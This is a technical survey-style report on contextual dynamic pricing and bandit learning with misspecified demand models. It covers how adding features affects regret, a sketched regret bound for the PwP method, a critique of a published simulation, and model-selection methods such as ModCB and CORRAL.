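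The comparison may also favour the new method, because its algorithm selects the target β and the final parameters by their decision loss on test data. The paper describes no such selection for the other two methods. If the reported losses come from the same test data, those for the new method are too optimistic. A 2025 version of the work, *Contextual Optimization Under Model Misspecification* by Bennouna, Zhang and colleagues, also reports better performance than existing methods.

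Removing features sometimes improved the new method's results. Bennouna and colleagues suggest that the method overfits when the class is large, which is plausible because the full model had 155 parameters and was trained on only 20 cases. A larger class can reduce the policy gap and still lead to worse decisions when data are scarce.

The best method may therefore depend on how wrong the model is. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) compares maximum likelihood with methods that minimise decision error. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) studies models that are only slightly wrong.

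### From fixed datasets to online learning

The surrogates from Bennouna and colleagues and from Gupta and Huang both use a fixed dataset that records the cost of every option. With full feedback and independent contexts, a learner could use them online by refitting its model each time the amount of data doubled. When the possible decisions form a polyhedron, Gupta and Huang's bound on the excess loss after n cases is of order 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the learner finds the global minimum at every refit, its regret against the best proper policy over T rounds is then at most of order √T, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

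Pricing is harder because the seller sees only the revenue from the price it charged. Gupta and Huang note that their framework can represent personalised pricing, for example by treating each possible price as an option whose cost is minus the revenue. But the seller would have to estimate the missing revenues by randomising prices and reweighting the results, which makes the data noisier and costs revenue while the seller learns.

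## When does adding features bring regret back to sublinear?

Adding features enlarges the hypothesis class, which can reduce the policy gap g. Because of the linear term gT, a fixed set of extra features can make regret sublinear only if it reduces g to zero. If every fixed set leaves some gap, the learner has to keep adding features as T grows.

*Smooth Contextual Bandits* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2019) points out that methods built on linear or other parametric models may have linear regret in practice, because such models are usually not exactly right.

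### When a fixed expansion is enough

Suppose customers follow Model A, while the seller uses Model B with a longer list of q features, x̃, that it calculates from x. Under Model A, the chance of a sale at price p is S((p − x·θ)/(x·η)). Under the expanded Model B it is S(p(x̃·η′) − x̃·θ′), where θ′ and η′ have q entries each. The two agree at every price if

x̃·η′ = 1/(x·η) and x̃·θ′ = (x·θ)/(x·η)

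If weighted sums of the new features can reproduce both functions, the expanded class contains the true process. If the parameters also stay within the limits of PwP's original guarantee, that guarantee applies with q in place of d, and regret is at most of order √(qT log T).

Adding features can always bring regret back to sublinear when there are only a few different products. In an earlier example, three products had feature values z = 0, 1 and 2 with scales of 1, 2 and 3, and no straight line in z could match the reciprocals 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The quadratic 1 − (2/3)z + (1/6)z² matches all three, and another quadratic matches the three values of (x·θ)/(x·η), so adding z² as a feature is enough. But if a fourth product arrives with z = 3 and a scale of 4, the first quadratic gives 0.5 instead of the correct reciprocal, 0.25, and the seller needs z³ as well. With n products, n suitable features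 always suffice, but the seller is then learning about each product separately.

A fixed expansion also works for any number of products if the seller knows their relative scales, r(x). Both functions are then weighted sums of d + 1 features: 1/r(x) and each of the d original features divided by r(x).

### How fast the feature set must grow

In most problems the features vary continuously, and no short list of added features reproduces the true function exactly, but the seller can still approximate it. If each of the d features lies between 0 and 1, the seller can divide the space of contexts into q equal cells, each of width q^(−1/d). If the true function changes at a limited rate, a constant in each cell is off by at most order q^(−1/d). If the function has s bounded derivatives, a polynomial of degree s − 1 in each cell reduces the error to order q^(−s/d). *Parameter-Adaptive Dynamic Pricing*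 (Gong and Zhang, 2025) approximates a demand curve in this way, with price as the only variable. The approximation error vanishes when demand is a polynomial of low enough degree.

Now suppose that learning with q features costs √(qT) and leaves a policy gap of q^(−s/d). Regret is then of order

√(qT) + T·q^(−s/d)

More features increase the first term and reduce the second. The terms are equal when q^(1/2 + s/d) = √T, which gives

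q = T^(d/(d+2s)) and regret of order T^((d+s)/(d+2s))

With two features and two derivatives, q is T^(1/3) and regret is of order T^(2/3). The table shows the average regret per round in this case, with all constants set to 1.

| Rounds (T) | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = T^(1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.132 | 0.110 | 0.093 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.103 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.100 | 0.011 | 0.004 |

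With ten features, the average regret never falls below 0.1, and with 100 it never falls below 0.01. It goes to zero only if the set of features grows with T. A learner that doesn't know T can again use periods that double in length, and use a larger set in each.

No method can improve on this rate in general. Suppose there are two actions and 100 cells. In each cell one action is better by 0.01, and which one is better is unrelated to which is better in the other cells. Over a million rounds, each cell gets 10,000 rounds. If rewards have a variance of 1, the average of 10,000 rewards has a standard error of 0.01, so the learner cannot reliably tell which action is better. It loses on the order of 0.01 per round, or 10,000 in total, which is T^(2/3) for T = 1,000,000.

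The rule assumes that learning adds regret of only √(qT), but some methods have higher regret. Han, Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Price and Stock Under Contextual and Censored Demand*, study a seller who chooses a price and a stock level and models demand as a weighted sum of q known functions. When revenue has a single well-curved peak, they prove regret of order q√T log T. If the gap again shrinks as 1/q, the best q is about T^(1/4) and regret is of order T^(3/4), ignoring the logarithm. At a million rounds that is about 32,000, instead of 10,000 under the rule. In their 1,000-round simulations, regret rose steadily as q increased from 4 to 12.

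### Rates in the literature

For contextual bandits with a fixed number of actions, the growth rule gives the optimal rate. *Beyond UCB* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2020) proves upper and lower bounds that match T^((d+s)/(d+2s)) up to logarithmic factors. Hu and colleagues show that regret can be lower when two actions are almost equally good in only a few contexts. If α measures how rare these contexts are, the exponent becomes (d + s − αs)/(d + 2s), which is the growth rule when α = 0. For example, when d = s = 2, raising α from 0 to 1 lowers regret from T^(2/3) to T^(1/3).

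In pricing, the rate depends on the shape of the revenue curve. If every curve has a single peak and is quadratic around it, the loss depends on the squared error, so q^(−2s/d) replaces q^(−s/d) in the growth rule and the rate becomes T^((d+2s)/(d+4s)). For s = 1, this is T^((d+2)/(d+4)). According to a survey table in *Improved Algorithms for Contextual Dynamic Pricing* (Tullii, Gaucher and colleagues, 2024), Chen and Gallego proved that this rate is optimal for this case.

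Tullii and colleagues drop the assumption about the peak. They assume that the chance of a sale changes at a limited rate with the price, and that the typical valuation has smoothness s of at most 1, meaning that it changes by at most a constant times the distance between contexts to the power s. The seller needs about q/ε² rounds with random prices to learn the typical valuation in each of q cells to within ε. After that, errors can reduce revenue by order ε per round. With ε = q^(−s/d), the losses from random prices and from later errors are equal when each is about T^((d+2s)/(d+3s)). For two features, s = 1 and a million rounds, the seller uses about 250 cells and sets random prices in about 63,000 rounds.

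Han, Liang and colleagues (2026) find in *Nonparametric Contextual Pricing and Inventory Learning under Censored Demand* that the same rate is optimal for a seller who also chooses a stock level. If expected profit is twice smooth in the price, the seller can compare fewer prices, and the optimal rate improves slightly. The table compares these results for two features and smoothness 1.

| Problem | Source | Rate | Exponent |
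|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of actions | Foster and Rakhlin | T^((d+s)/(d+2s)) | 0.75 |
| Fixed number of actions, α = 1 | Hu and colleagues | T^(d/(d+2s)) | 0.50 |
| Prices, quadratic peak | Chen and Gallego | T^((d+2)/(d+4)) | 0.67 |
| Prices, any revenue shape | Tullii and colleagues | T^((d+2s)/(d+3s)) | 0.80 |
| Prices and stock, profit twice smooth in price | Han and colleagues | T^((2d+3s)/(2d+5s)) | 0.78 |

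Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Minimax Optimality in Contextual Dynamic Pricing with General Valuation Models*, prove regret of order T^(2/3) times a factor for the difficulty of estimating the valuation function. The exponent doesn't depend on d because their class of valuation functions is fixed and contains the truth. They write that this improves on Chen and Gallego's rate when there are two or more features, but the comparison depends on that assumption. For linear valuations with q features, the factor is q^(1/3). If the truth is only known to be smooth, q has to grow, and balancing q^(1/3)T^(2/3) against T·q^(−s/d) gives T^((d+2s)/(d+3s)) again. This is the rate of Tullii and colleagues, and for s = 1 it is worse than Chen and Gallego's.

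### Approximating Model A with polynomials

Model A is much easier to approximate than a general smooth function. The function 1/u, where u = x·η is the scale, has derivatives of every order as long as u stays away from zero, so a single polynomial can approximate it well without cells.

For u between 0.25 and 1, the best straight line is 4.5 − 4u, which is off by 0.5 at u = 0.25, 0.5 and 1. For higher degrees, an exact formula quoted in *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) gives the best polynomial of degree k a largest error of 1.5·3^(−k), so each extra degree cuts the error to a third.

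The seller doesn't know η, so it can't use powers of u as features. But u is a weighted sum of the original features, so a polynomial of degree k in u is a weighted sum of products of up to k of those features. Multiplying by x·θ adds one more factor, so the expanded list must contain a constant and all products of up to k + 1 original features, including squares and higher powers.

Both fitted functions then contain the same polynomial, which cancels when Model B divides one by the other to get the typical valuation. The typical valuation is therefore exactly right, and only the scale is wrong. For a product with a typical valuation of 1, a scale of 0.5 and logistic noise, the best price is 1, which earns 0.5 per round. The straight-line fit gives 2.5 for the reciprocal of the scale instead of 2, so the seller charges 0.906 and loses 0.0045 per round.

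| Degree k | Largest error in 1/u | Revenue lost in a million rounds | Features if d = 2 | Features if d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4,500 | 6 | 66 |
| 3 | 0.056 | 90 | 15 | 1,001 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.13 | 36 | 19,448 |

The third column is for this product and assumes that the error in 1/u takes its largest value.

With two original features and k = 3, regret is still linear in theory. But the gap is only 0.00009 per round, so it would take almost two billion rounds to add up to more than a regret from learning of √(15T). A fixed expansion can therefore be good enough for any realistic number of rounds, if the seller finds the best policy in the expanded class.

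### PwP with a slightly wrong model

Finding that policy is the harder part, because PwP's proof requires a correct model. As of late 2026, no published paper appears to give a regret bound for PwP when the model is wrong. The derivation below is this report's own adaptation of Xu and Wang's proof, and it is a sketch, not an established theorem.

We call the number inside S the index. If the closest model in the expanded class has an index within ε of the true one for every product and every allowed price, its error in expected revenue is at most a constant times ε. Let aₜ and bₜ be the differences between the seller's estimates of u and β in Model B and the values in this closest model.

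The first inequality in the proof barely changes. The greedy price is now off for one more reason, because the closest model is itself slightly wrong, and this adds order ε² per round:

regret ≤ C₁ Σ(aₜ² + bₜ²) + C₁(δ² + ε²)T

The second inequality failed because some wrong estimates can have a lower log loss than the closest model, but the curvature limits how much lower. In the earlier example, a change of h in the index changed the expected loss by 0.05h + 0.124h², which never falls below about −0.005. The size of this limit is proportional to the square of the slope, which is 0.05 here and of order ε in general.

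The expected excess log loss is therefore at least a constant times h² minus a constant times ε². The random price shift again ensures that h² averages at least a constant times δ²(aₜ² + bₜ²). Summing over rounds gives

Σ(aₜ² + bₜ²) ≤ C₂ × (surrogate regret + ε²T)/δ²

The third inequality survives, because the Online Newton Step's guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes. With q features it limits the surrogate regret to order q log T. Together, the three steps give a regret of order

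(q log T + ε²T)/δ² + δ²T

The best shift now satisfies δ⁴ = (q log T)/T + ε², and the bound becomes

√(qT log T) + εT

The seller has to use larger shifts than before. With q = 2, ε = 0.01, 100 million rounds and all constants set to 1, PwP's original formula gives a δ of about 0.025 and a regret bound of 16.6 million. Raising δ to 0.1 reduces the bound to 2 million. To make this adjustment, the seller has to know roughly how wrong its model is.

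The closest published result is a theorem by Foster and Rakhlin about SquareCB, a method for bandits with K actions. SquareCB fits a model by squared error and tries an action less often the further its predicted reward falls below the best. If R is the regret of its predictions and ε measures the model's error, its regret over T rounds against any policy is at most 2√(KTR) + 5ε√K·T. This bound has the same form as PwP's because, for both methods, model error adds order ε²T to the prediction regret, and the method's regret is roughly the square root of the product of T and that total. SquareCB's settings also depend on ε. The theorem doesn't cover PwP, which can charge any price in a range instead of choosing among K actions.

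The εT term may be too pessimistic, since the derivation does not show that PwP loses this much. The policy gap is only of order ε², so a seller who found the best proper policy would lose order ε²T. With ε = 0.01 and a million rounds, ε²T is 100 and εT is 10,000. The larger term appears because shifts of size δ make it hard to separate an error in the model from an error in the estimated scale.

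### Letting the degree grow with T

The seller can now choose a polynomial degree k high enough to make εT no larger than √T. For prices within 1 of the typical valuation, the polynomial has an index error of at most 1.5·3^(−k), which is below 1/√T when k is slightly more than half the base-3 logarithm of T. For a million rounds, k = 7 is enough.

The number of features then grows as (log T)^d, so the bound is of order √T·(log T)^((d+1)/2). Increasing d raises only the power of log T in this bound, whereas under the growth rule for general smooth functions it raises the power of T itself.

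The regret bound can still be large. For two original features and a million rounds, the expanded list has 45 entries and √(qT log T) is about 25,000. For ten features, the list has 43,758 entries and the value is about 778,000. With ten features and the constants set to 1, bringing the average regret below 0.1 per round would take roughly 700 million rounds.

The derivation also depends on several assumptions:

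- The seller knows the noise distribution, which meets Xu and Wang's log-concavity condition.
- The scale x·η stays between two known positive limits. If u can be as low as 0.01 instead of 0.25, each extra degree reduces the error by only 18 per cent, and reaching an error of 0.002 takes a polynomial of degree 51.
- Prices are bounded, and the fitted scale stays positive for every product.
- The coefficients of the expanded model stay bounded as the degree grows.

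The last assumption fails for ordinary powers. A good approximation of degree 6, written as a sum of powers of u, has coefficients whose sizes add up to about 1,650, and the total nearly triples with each further degree. The constant in the Online Newton Step's bound grows with the size of the allowed parameters, so such large coefficients would remove most of the gain. Chebyshev polynomials avoid this problem. They are combinations of powers of u whose values stay between -1 and 1 on the chosen range, and when the same approximation is written with them, the sizes of its coefficients add up to less than 4 at every degree. With several original features, the constant can still grow as a power of q, which would add further powers of log T.

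### Information the seller does not have

Extra features are functions of what the seller observes, so they can't supply missing information. If the seller in the two-type example can't see a customer's type, adding features won't raise its earnings from 5 per round to 7. Its regret can still be sublinear, because the global optimum also uses only the observed context and so falls to 5 per round.

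Hidden types cause a second problem, because extra features let u and β vary more flexibly between products but don't change the shape of S. In the two-type example, the chance of a sale drops in two steps as the price rises, and no single logistic curve can match that. Lykouris and colleagues deal with hidden types by learning how common each type is, instead of treating the differences between types as noise of a known shape.

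A seller who doesn't know the noise distribution must also learn the shape of S. Xu and Wang (2026) explain that if the seller knows only that the chance of a sale changes at a limited rate with the price, T^(2/3) is the best possible rate, even when valuations are linear in the features. For a million rounds that is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T. If the demand curve has smoothness s, *Minimax-Optimal Semiparametric Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Multimodal Revenue* proves an optimal rate of T^((s+1)/(2s+1)). This is the growth rule with d = 1, as expected, since the unknown curve depends on a single number. *Dynamic Contextual Pricing with Doubly Non-Parametric Random Utility Models* (2024) assumes no fixed form for the valuation function or the noise distribution, and its regret depends on how quickly the seller can estimate the two.

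### Too many dimensions

The growth rule gives sublinear regret for any d, but the average regret per round can fall very slowly. For s = 2, it takes a million rounds to fall to 0.01 if d is 2, and 10¹⁴ rounds if d is 10.

The seller can do better if the unknown function is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. The seller can then use m new features for each original one, so q is dm and the error is of order m^(−s) for a fixed d. The exponent becomes (1 + s)/(1 + 2s), or 0.6 for s = 2, however many original features there are. But if the true function contains interactions between features, the policy gap returns. Chai and colleagues describe a middle ground between fully parametric and fully flexible pricing, in which models combine a simple structure for the features with a flexible demand curve.

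### Features that add nothing

Adding a feature does not always enlarge the class. If the list already contains a product's weight in kilograms, adding its weight in pounds leaves the class and the policy gap unchanged, because any weighted sum of the two is a multiple of the weight in kilograms. Such copies need not raise the Online Newton Step's regret much, since that regret depends on how many independent directions the features span, but they can make the expanded class look larger than it is.

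Powers can also be redundant. In the earlier bundle example, both features were always 0 or 1, so every power of a feature equaled the feature itself, and adding powers would leave the model wrong. Adding one interaction, the product of the two features, would make the model exact, because each of the three packages could then have its own typical valuation and scale.

### When errors multiply

Foster and colleagues' regret bound for linear bandits with many actions contains a term of order ε√d·T, where ε is the model error and d is the number of features. Expanding to q features changes this term to ε√q·T, so the bound becomes sublinear only if ε falls faster than √q rises.

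If ε is q^(−s/d), the product ε√q is q^(1/2 − s/d), which shrinks as q grows only if s is greater than d/2. With three features and s = 1, a finer grid makes this term larger. With d = s = 2 it shrinks, but balancing it against the learning term q√T gives regret of order T^(5/6), ignoring logarithms, instead of T^(2/3). The polynomials for 1/u do better because their error falls exponentially with the degree. From k = 1 to k = 6, ε√q falls from 1.2 to 0.01 for two original features and from 4.1 to 0.29 for ten.

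SquareCB replaces the factor √q with √K, which doesn't grow with the expansion. For pricing, Gong and Zhang report better bounds in both of their papers than they would get by applying methods for misspecified linear bandits directly. They attribute this mainly to the error in a given round being the same for every price. Such an error doesn't change how the prices rank, whereas the hardest bandit problems rely on errors that differ between actions.

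## Does the published experiment show sublinear regret under a wrong model?

Xu and Wang found sublinear regret with a wrong model over 65,536 rounds, but their experiment can't show what caused it or whether it would continue over more rounds.

### The test

In the simulation, customers follow Model A, in which the typical valuation x·θ and the scale x·η are both linear in the features. PwP wrongly assumes Model B but uses an expanded list of features. Xu and Wang compare it with RMLP-2, which they changed to fit Model A, the correct model, to the two original features by maximum likelihood. The contexts are random, and each method runs 20 times. The table compares the slopes of regret on log-log axes with those from the main experiment.

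| Customers follow | PwP fits | RMLP-2 fits | PwP slope | RMLP-2 slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | Model B | Model B | 0.557 | 0.552 |
| Model A | Model B, expanded features | Model A | 0.538 | 0.97 |

RMLP-2's regret was almost linear in the second experiment, although its model was correct and its policy gap was zero. The plot's vertical axis ends near 2,000, which implies that RMLP-2 lost roughly 0.03 per round.

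Xu and Wang conclude that PwP may have sublinear regret "within a certain time horizon" and warn that its regret may become linear once T is large enough. They suggest that the added features let Model B approximate Model A, much as a Taylor expansion would, and that non-convexity hurt RMLP-2, but they don't analyze either suggestion rigorously. Their December 2023 preprint has the same design, conclusions and warnings.

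### What the extra features add

The expansion keeps the original features x₁ and x₂ and adds powers of x₁ − 0.5 and x₂ − 0.5. Xu and Wang use only the powers 0 and 1, which gives six features: x₁, x₂, 1, 1, x₁ − 0.5 and x₂ − 0.5. Any weighted sum of these is a constant plus a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂, so the expansion adds only an intercept. Replacing 0.5 with another number would give the same class of functions.

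The intercept can still matter because, without it, Model B's typical valuation is a ratio of two weighted sums of the features. Making every feature 10 per cent larger leaves this ratio unchanged but raises Model A's typical valuation by 10 per cent. With an intercept, the seller can hold the denominator constant, so the typical valuation can be any weighted sum of the features, as in Model A. Every product then has the same scale.

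To get the scales right as well, a linear function would have to equal 1/(x·η). With continuously varying features like these, it can do so only if x·η is the same for every product. The larger class therefore does not generally contain the truth, although Xu and Wang suggest that it "probably" does. A policy gap generally remains, so PwP's regret must eventually become linear.

Adding higher powers would not necessarily close the gap. The formula raises each feature to a power separately, so it never produces the product x₁x₂. If both features affect the scale, 1/(x·η) contains interactions between them that no sum of single-feature functions can reproduce over a whole region of contexts.

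### A gap that may be too small to see

The remaining gap may be tiny, because the contexts probably varied little. In their main experiment, Xu and Wang drew both features from a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a randomly chosen covariance, then rescaled the feature vectors so that none was longer than 1. They don't report the covariance, θ or η, so the gap is unknown.

Suppose the features are independent with a standard deviation of 1 before rescaling, θ is (0.6, 0.6), η is (0.8, 0.2), and the noise has the main experiment's standard deviation of 0.5. If the rescaling divides each vector by its own length, about 95 per cent of the vectors point within 8 degrees of the diagonal. For these vectors, x·η varies only from 0.64 to 0.76, and a linear function with an intercept can match 1/(x·η) to within 0.06 per cent.

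Even without the intercept, the match is within 1.4 per cent. The loss from the resulting pricing errors is at most about 0.00003 per round, or 2 over the whole run. The expansion would then hardly be necessary, and the experiment would hardly test a wrong model. But the result depends on the covariance. Doubling the spread of the features would multiply this loss by about 16.

The intercept matters much more if the rescaling divides all the vectors by the same number, because their lengths then vary too. The best price in Model A rises in proportion to the vector's length, and Model B can't reproduce this without an intercept. In the example, this adds roughly 0.003 of regret per round, or close to 200 over the run, and adding the intercept removes nearly all of it. PwP's low regret would then be due in large part to the expansion, but the remaining gap would again be too small to notice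 in 65,536 rounds.

### What the slope can reveal

PwP's slope was slightly lower with the wrong model than with the right one, so the plot shows no sign of a linear term. However, the fitted slope of 0.538 between 512 and 65,536 rounds is compatible with one. If PwP's regret were exactly c√T + gT, that slope would mean that gT made up about 19 per cent of the regret at the end, and gT would overtake c√T after about 1.2 million rounds, 18 times as long as the experiment. The slope is also compatible with regret of order √(T log T), which has no linear term and a slope of about 0.56 over the same range.

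Another difficulty is that Xu and Wang plot how regret accumulates during runs of a single length, whereas their theorem is about runs of different lengths, each with its own price shift. A shift that stays the same throughout a run adds about the same regret in every round, so the plotted curve has a linear term even if the model is right. For this run length and noise, the theorem limits the shift to about 0.04, which would add about 0.002 to the regret per round in the example above.

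The ICML version of the paper also suggests a shift that shrinks roughly as 1/√t during the run, which would add almost nothing to the total regret. Xu and Wang don't say which version they simulated. If the shift was constant, a longer run could show linear growth caused by the shift rather than by the wrong model. A better test would use separate runs of different lengths and reset the shift for each.

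### Why RMLP-2 did worse

The two methods differ in so many ways that the comparison can't identify the cause.

| | PwP | RMLP-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | B (wrong) | A (right) |
| Features | Six, equivalent to two and an intercept | Two |
| Likelihood | Convex | Not convex |
| Fitting method | One Online Newton Step per round | Maximum likelihood, once per episode |
| Data used | Every round | The first round of each episode |
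| Exploration | A small shift in every round | An occasional random price |

RMLP-2 fits its model to much less data, with about 32 usable outcomes after 512 rounds. This alone probably doesn't explain the linear regret, because RMLP-2 followed the same schedule in the main experiment and had a slope of 0.552. The likelihood was convex in that experiment, so non-convexity is a plausible cause, but the customers' model also differed between the two experiments.

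Model A has no false minima when all products have the same features. The simulation was close to that case if its contexts were as similar as in the first version of the example. If non-convexity was the cause, the search would then be more likely to have stalled on a plateau than in a false minimum.

Several further experiments could separate these causes:

- **Calculate the policy gap directly.** The true demand is known in a simulation, so a researcher can search the expanded class for the policy with the highest expected revenue. This gives g without any learning, and it would show at once whether the model was wrong enough to matter.
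- **Run PwP without the expansion.** If its regret barely changed, the added features would not explain the result.
- **Add higher powers and products of features.** The policy gap should shrink, while the cost of learning should rise.
- **Start RMLP-2's search at the true parameters, or use a global solver.** A slope near 0.5 would point to the search as the cause. A slope still near 1 would point to the data or the estimator.
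- **Let RMLP-2 fit the expanded Model B.** It would then have the same class and convex likelihood as PwP but keep its own schedule.
- **Use longer runs.** PwP's updates are cheap, so separate runs of up to several million rounds should be practical.

### Other simulations with wrong demand models

*Context-Based Dynamic Pricing with Online Clustering* (Miao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) studies a seller with many products that each sell rarely. Its method, CSMP, groups products that seem to have similar demand and pools their data. CSMP assumes the chance of a sale is a logistic function of a weighted sum of the price and five features. In one simulation with 100 products and 30,000 rounds, the true formula also contained the squares and cubes of the price and features.

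Miao and colleagues compared CSMP with a version that used the correct formula. The two versions' regret, measured as a percentage of the highest possible revenue, differed by 3.48 percentage points. CSMP lost about 8.3 per cent in a simulation where its logistic model was correct. Miao and colleagues conclude that the method is "rather robust" to this kind of error.

Their measure could reveal a linear term, because the highest possible revenue grows in proportion to T. Sublinear regret therefore makes the percentage fall towards zero, while a policy gap keeps it above some positive level. But Miao and colleagues don't test whether the difference was still shrinking. If it settled at 3.48 points, the wrong model would have linear regret. The policy gap could be larger than this difference, because the version that used the correct formula had to learn 19 parameters instead of 7 and so probably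 lost more revenue while learning.

The same paper reports a simulation in which demand was generated by a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, based on sales data from the retailer Alibaba. Methods that grouped products earned more than those that did not, and their advantage was larger than when demand was logistic. In a field test on 40 Alibaba products over 30 days, revenue per customer rose 10.14 per cent from the previous month, compared with 4.39 per cent for products that kept the company's usual pricing. These results suggest that a method with an imperfect model can beat the available alternatives. They can't show how regret grows, because the researchers compared each method's revenue with that of other methods, not with what the best possible prices would have earned.

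*Fairness-aware Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (Liu and Sun, 2025) studies a seller whose prices can differ only by a limited amount between two groups of buyers, some of whom may misreport their group to get a lower price. The seller charges random prices for about 10√T rounds, fits a linear demand model for each group, and doesn't update the estimates after that. Liu and Sun test two kinds of misspecification. In Case 1, true demand depends on x₁² instead of x₁. Case 2 keeps that change and also replaces x₂ with x₁x₂.

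Regret was higher than with a correct model, and higher in Case 2 than in Case 1. Liu and Sun attribute this to the greater mismatch, which makes the parameter estimates less accurate. They don't estimate how fast regret grows or test for a linear term. Their method still had much lower regret than the benchmark. But disadvantaged buyers always misreport their group in the benchmark, which can cause linear regret even when the demand model is correct.

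The loss in this simulation would remain even with unlimited data, because the fitted prices ignore how demand varies with x₁² and x₁x₂. The features are independent and uniform between −2 and 2, so these two terms are uncorrelated with every term in the linear model. If we ignore the limits on prices and on the difference between groups, the policy gap is about 4 per cent of the highest possible revenue in Case 1 and 20 per cent in Case 2. Regret is therefore linear in both cases. Adding the two terms to the model would reduce both gaps to zero.

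## How can a learner choose features without knowing how wrong its model is?

Unlike a researcher running a simulation, a real seller doesn't know which terms its model lacks, so it can't calculate the model error ε or the policy gap g. The number of features that best balances the policy gap against the regret from learning depends on ε, but Foster and colleagues note that it does not appear possible to estimate ε without knowing the true expected rewards.

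With full feedback, the seller could try every feature set at once with little extra regret, by running one learner for each set's class of policies and combining them with a method like weighted majority. *Open Problem* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and Luo, 2020) gives regret of order √(T(log N + log m)) over T rounds for the m-th class on the list, where N is the number of policies in that class. If N is a million and m is 10, not knowing the right class adds about 8 per cent to the regret. Bandit feedback rules this method out, because the seller doesn't see how the suggestions it ignored would have done.

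### Why a good fit is not enough

Suppose the chance of a sale at price p is 1 − p/10 up to a price of 6, and the 40 per cent of customers who would pay 6 would also pay 9. A seller who has tried only prices between 4 and 6 fits a straight line. The line matches demand perfectly at those prices, so adding p² or p³ doesn't improve the fit. The best price under the line is 5, which earns 2.5 per round, but a price of 9 would earn 3.6.

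No test of fit on these data can reveal the mistake. To find it, the seller has to charge something close to 9. If the line is right, that price earns only 0.9 per round, a loss of 1.6. About 30 such rounds are enough to tell a 40 per cent chance of a sale from a 10 per cent chance, so the total loss if the line is right is 48. The loss is much larger if the better action is one of many, as in the hidden-action problem.

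### Testing whether a larger class predicts better

One approach is to start with few features and add more only when the data show a need for them. Foster, Krishnamurthy and Luo (2019), in *Model selection for contextual bandits*, do this for nested linear classes, where each class contains all the features of the one before. In each round, their method, ModCB:

1. takes an action chosen by a bandit algorithm that does not need a correct model or, with a probability that shrinks as t^(−1/3), takes a random action
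2. uses the random rounds to estimate how much the best predictions of each larger class differ from those of the current class
3. moves to the smallest larger class for which this difference is clearly above zero, if there is one, and restarts the bandit algorithm there.

The random rounds provide data on actions that the current policy would never take. The comparison with larger classes is necessary because noisy rewards can make prediction errors large even when the model is right.

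Fitting a class with d features takes about d random rounds, which would waste revenue if the small class were good enough. ModCB needs only about √d random rounds, because it estimates how much the larger class would improve on the small one without estimating the coefficients. It averages products of pairs of separate observations, whose noise is independent and so cancels out. For 1,000 features, this takes about 32 random rounds instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

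If d is the size of the smallest correct class, ModCB's regret is at most of order T^(2/3)d^(1/3), ignoring logarithms. For ten features and a million rounds, this bound is about 21,500, compared with 3,200 for a learner that knows d. More random exploration early on would not close this gap, because every random action loses reward.

The theorem assumes that some class on the list is exactly right, which polynomial approximations to Model A generally aren't. It also requires the features to vary in every direction, and the bound gets worse as this variation shrinks. Powers of the same feature often rise and fall almost together, so the bound could be very large for a polynomial expansion.

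Foster, Krishnamurthy and Luo tested ModCB on a simulated problem with two actions and 1,000 features, of which only the first ten mattered. ModCB had lower regret than LinUCB using all 1,000 features. On average it also beat a learner given the right number of features, because it sometimes stayed with fewer than ten and learned a nearly optimal policy faster.

### Running several learners under a master

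The seller can instead run one learner for each feature set and use a master algorithm to choose which one to follow. An ordinary bandit algorithm is a poor master because it treats the learners as fixed actions. A learner with 28 features may earn less than one with 10 at first and more later, but an ordinary bandit algorithm could stop using it before it improves.

CORRAL, which Agarwal, Luo and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms*, keeps such learners in play. In each round:

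1. Every learner proposes an action.
2. The master picks a learner at random, according to its current probabilities, and takes that learner's action.
3. The master divides the observed loss by the probability of picking that learner and reports the result to it. The other learners receive a loss of zero.
4. The master lowers the probabilities of learners with high losses, but much more gently than a standard method would.
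5. If a learner's probability has halved since the last such adjustment, the master raises its learning rate for that learner, so that the probability can recover quickly if the results improve.

The division in step 3 keeps the average loss correct. If the master picks a learner with probability 0.1 and the loss is always 0.5, the learner receives a loss of 5 in a tenth of the rounds and zero in the rest. But its losses now vary much more, so CORRAL needs learners whose regret grows at most in proportion to the range of the losses. Agarwal and colleagues prove that some condition of this kind is necessary. They construct two learners for which every master that combines them has linear regret, even though one of the learners has constant regret on its own.

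If the best of M learners has a regret bound of R(T) on its own, CORRAL's regret is at most of order √(MT) + M·R(T), up to logarithmic factors. However, CORRAL's learning rate depends on R(T), which a seller doesn't know without knowing which feature set is best.

Foster and colleagues avoid this difficulty when the features are fixed and only ε is unknown. Their method, described earlier, runs copies of one learner with error levels of e⁻¹, e⁻², e⁻³ and so on, using 13 copies for a million rounds. Dividing by the probabilities inflates only the part of each copy's regret bound that does not involve ε, so they can set the master's learning rate without knowing ε.

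A single learner can sometimes adapt to an unknown model error without a master algorithm. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* uses a 2021 finding by Takemura and colleagues that SupLinUCB does this. In *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits*, not knowing the model error ε multiplies the misspecification term by only log T.

Missing data is also a problem for masters. *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) points out that if each candidate learns separately, an inactive one may depend on data that was never collected. Its method therefore uses one shared estimate for all candidates. In the experiments in *Bayesian Online Model Selection* (2026), sharing data among learners consistently improved the results. A more basic obstacle for masters arises when an action's reward rises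 the more often the learner takes it. *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2025) proves an impossibility result for that case.

### Dropping learners that miss their promised regret

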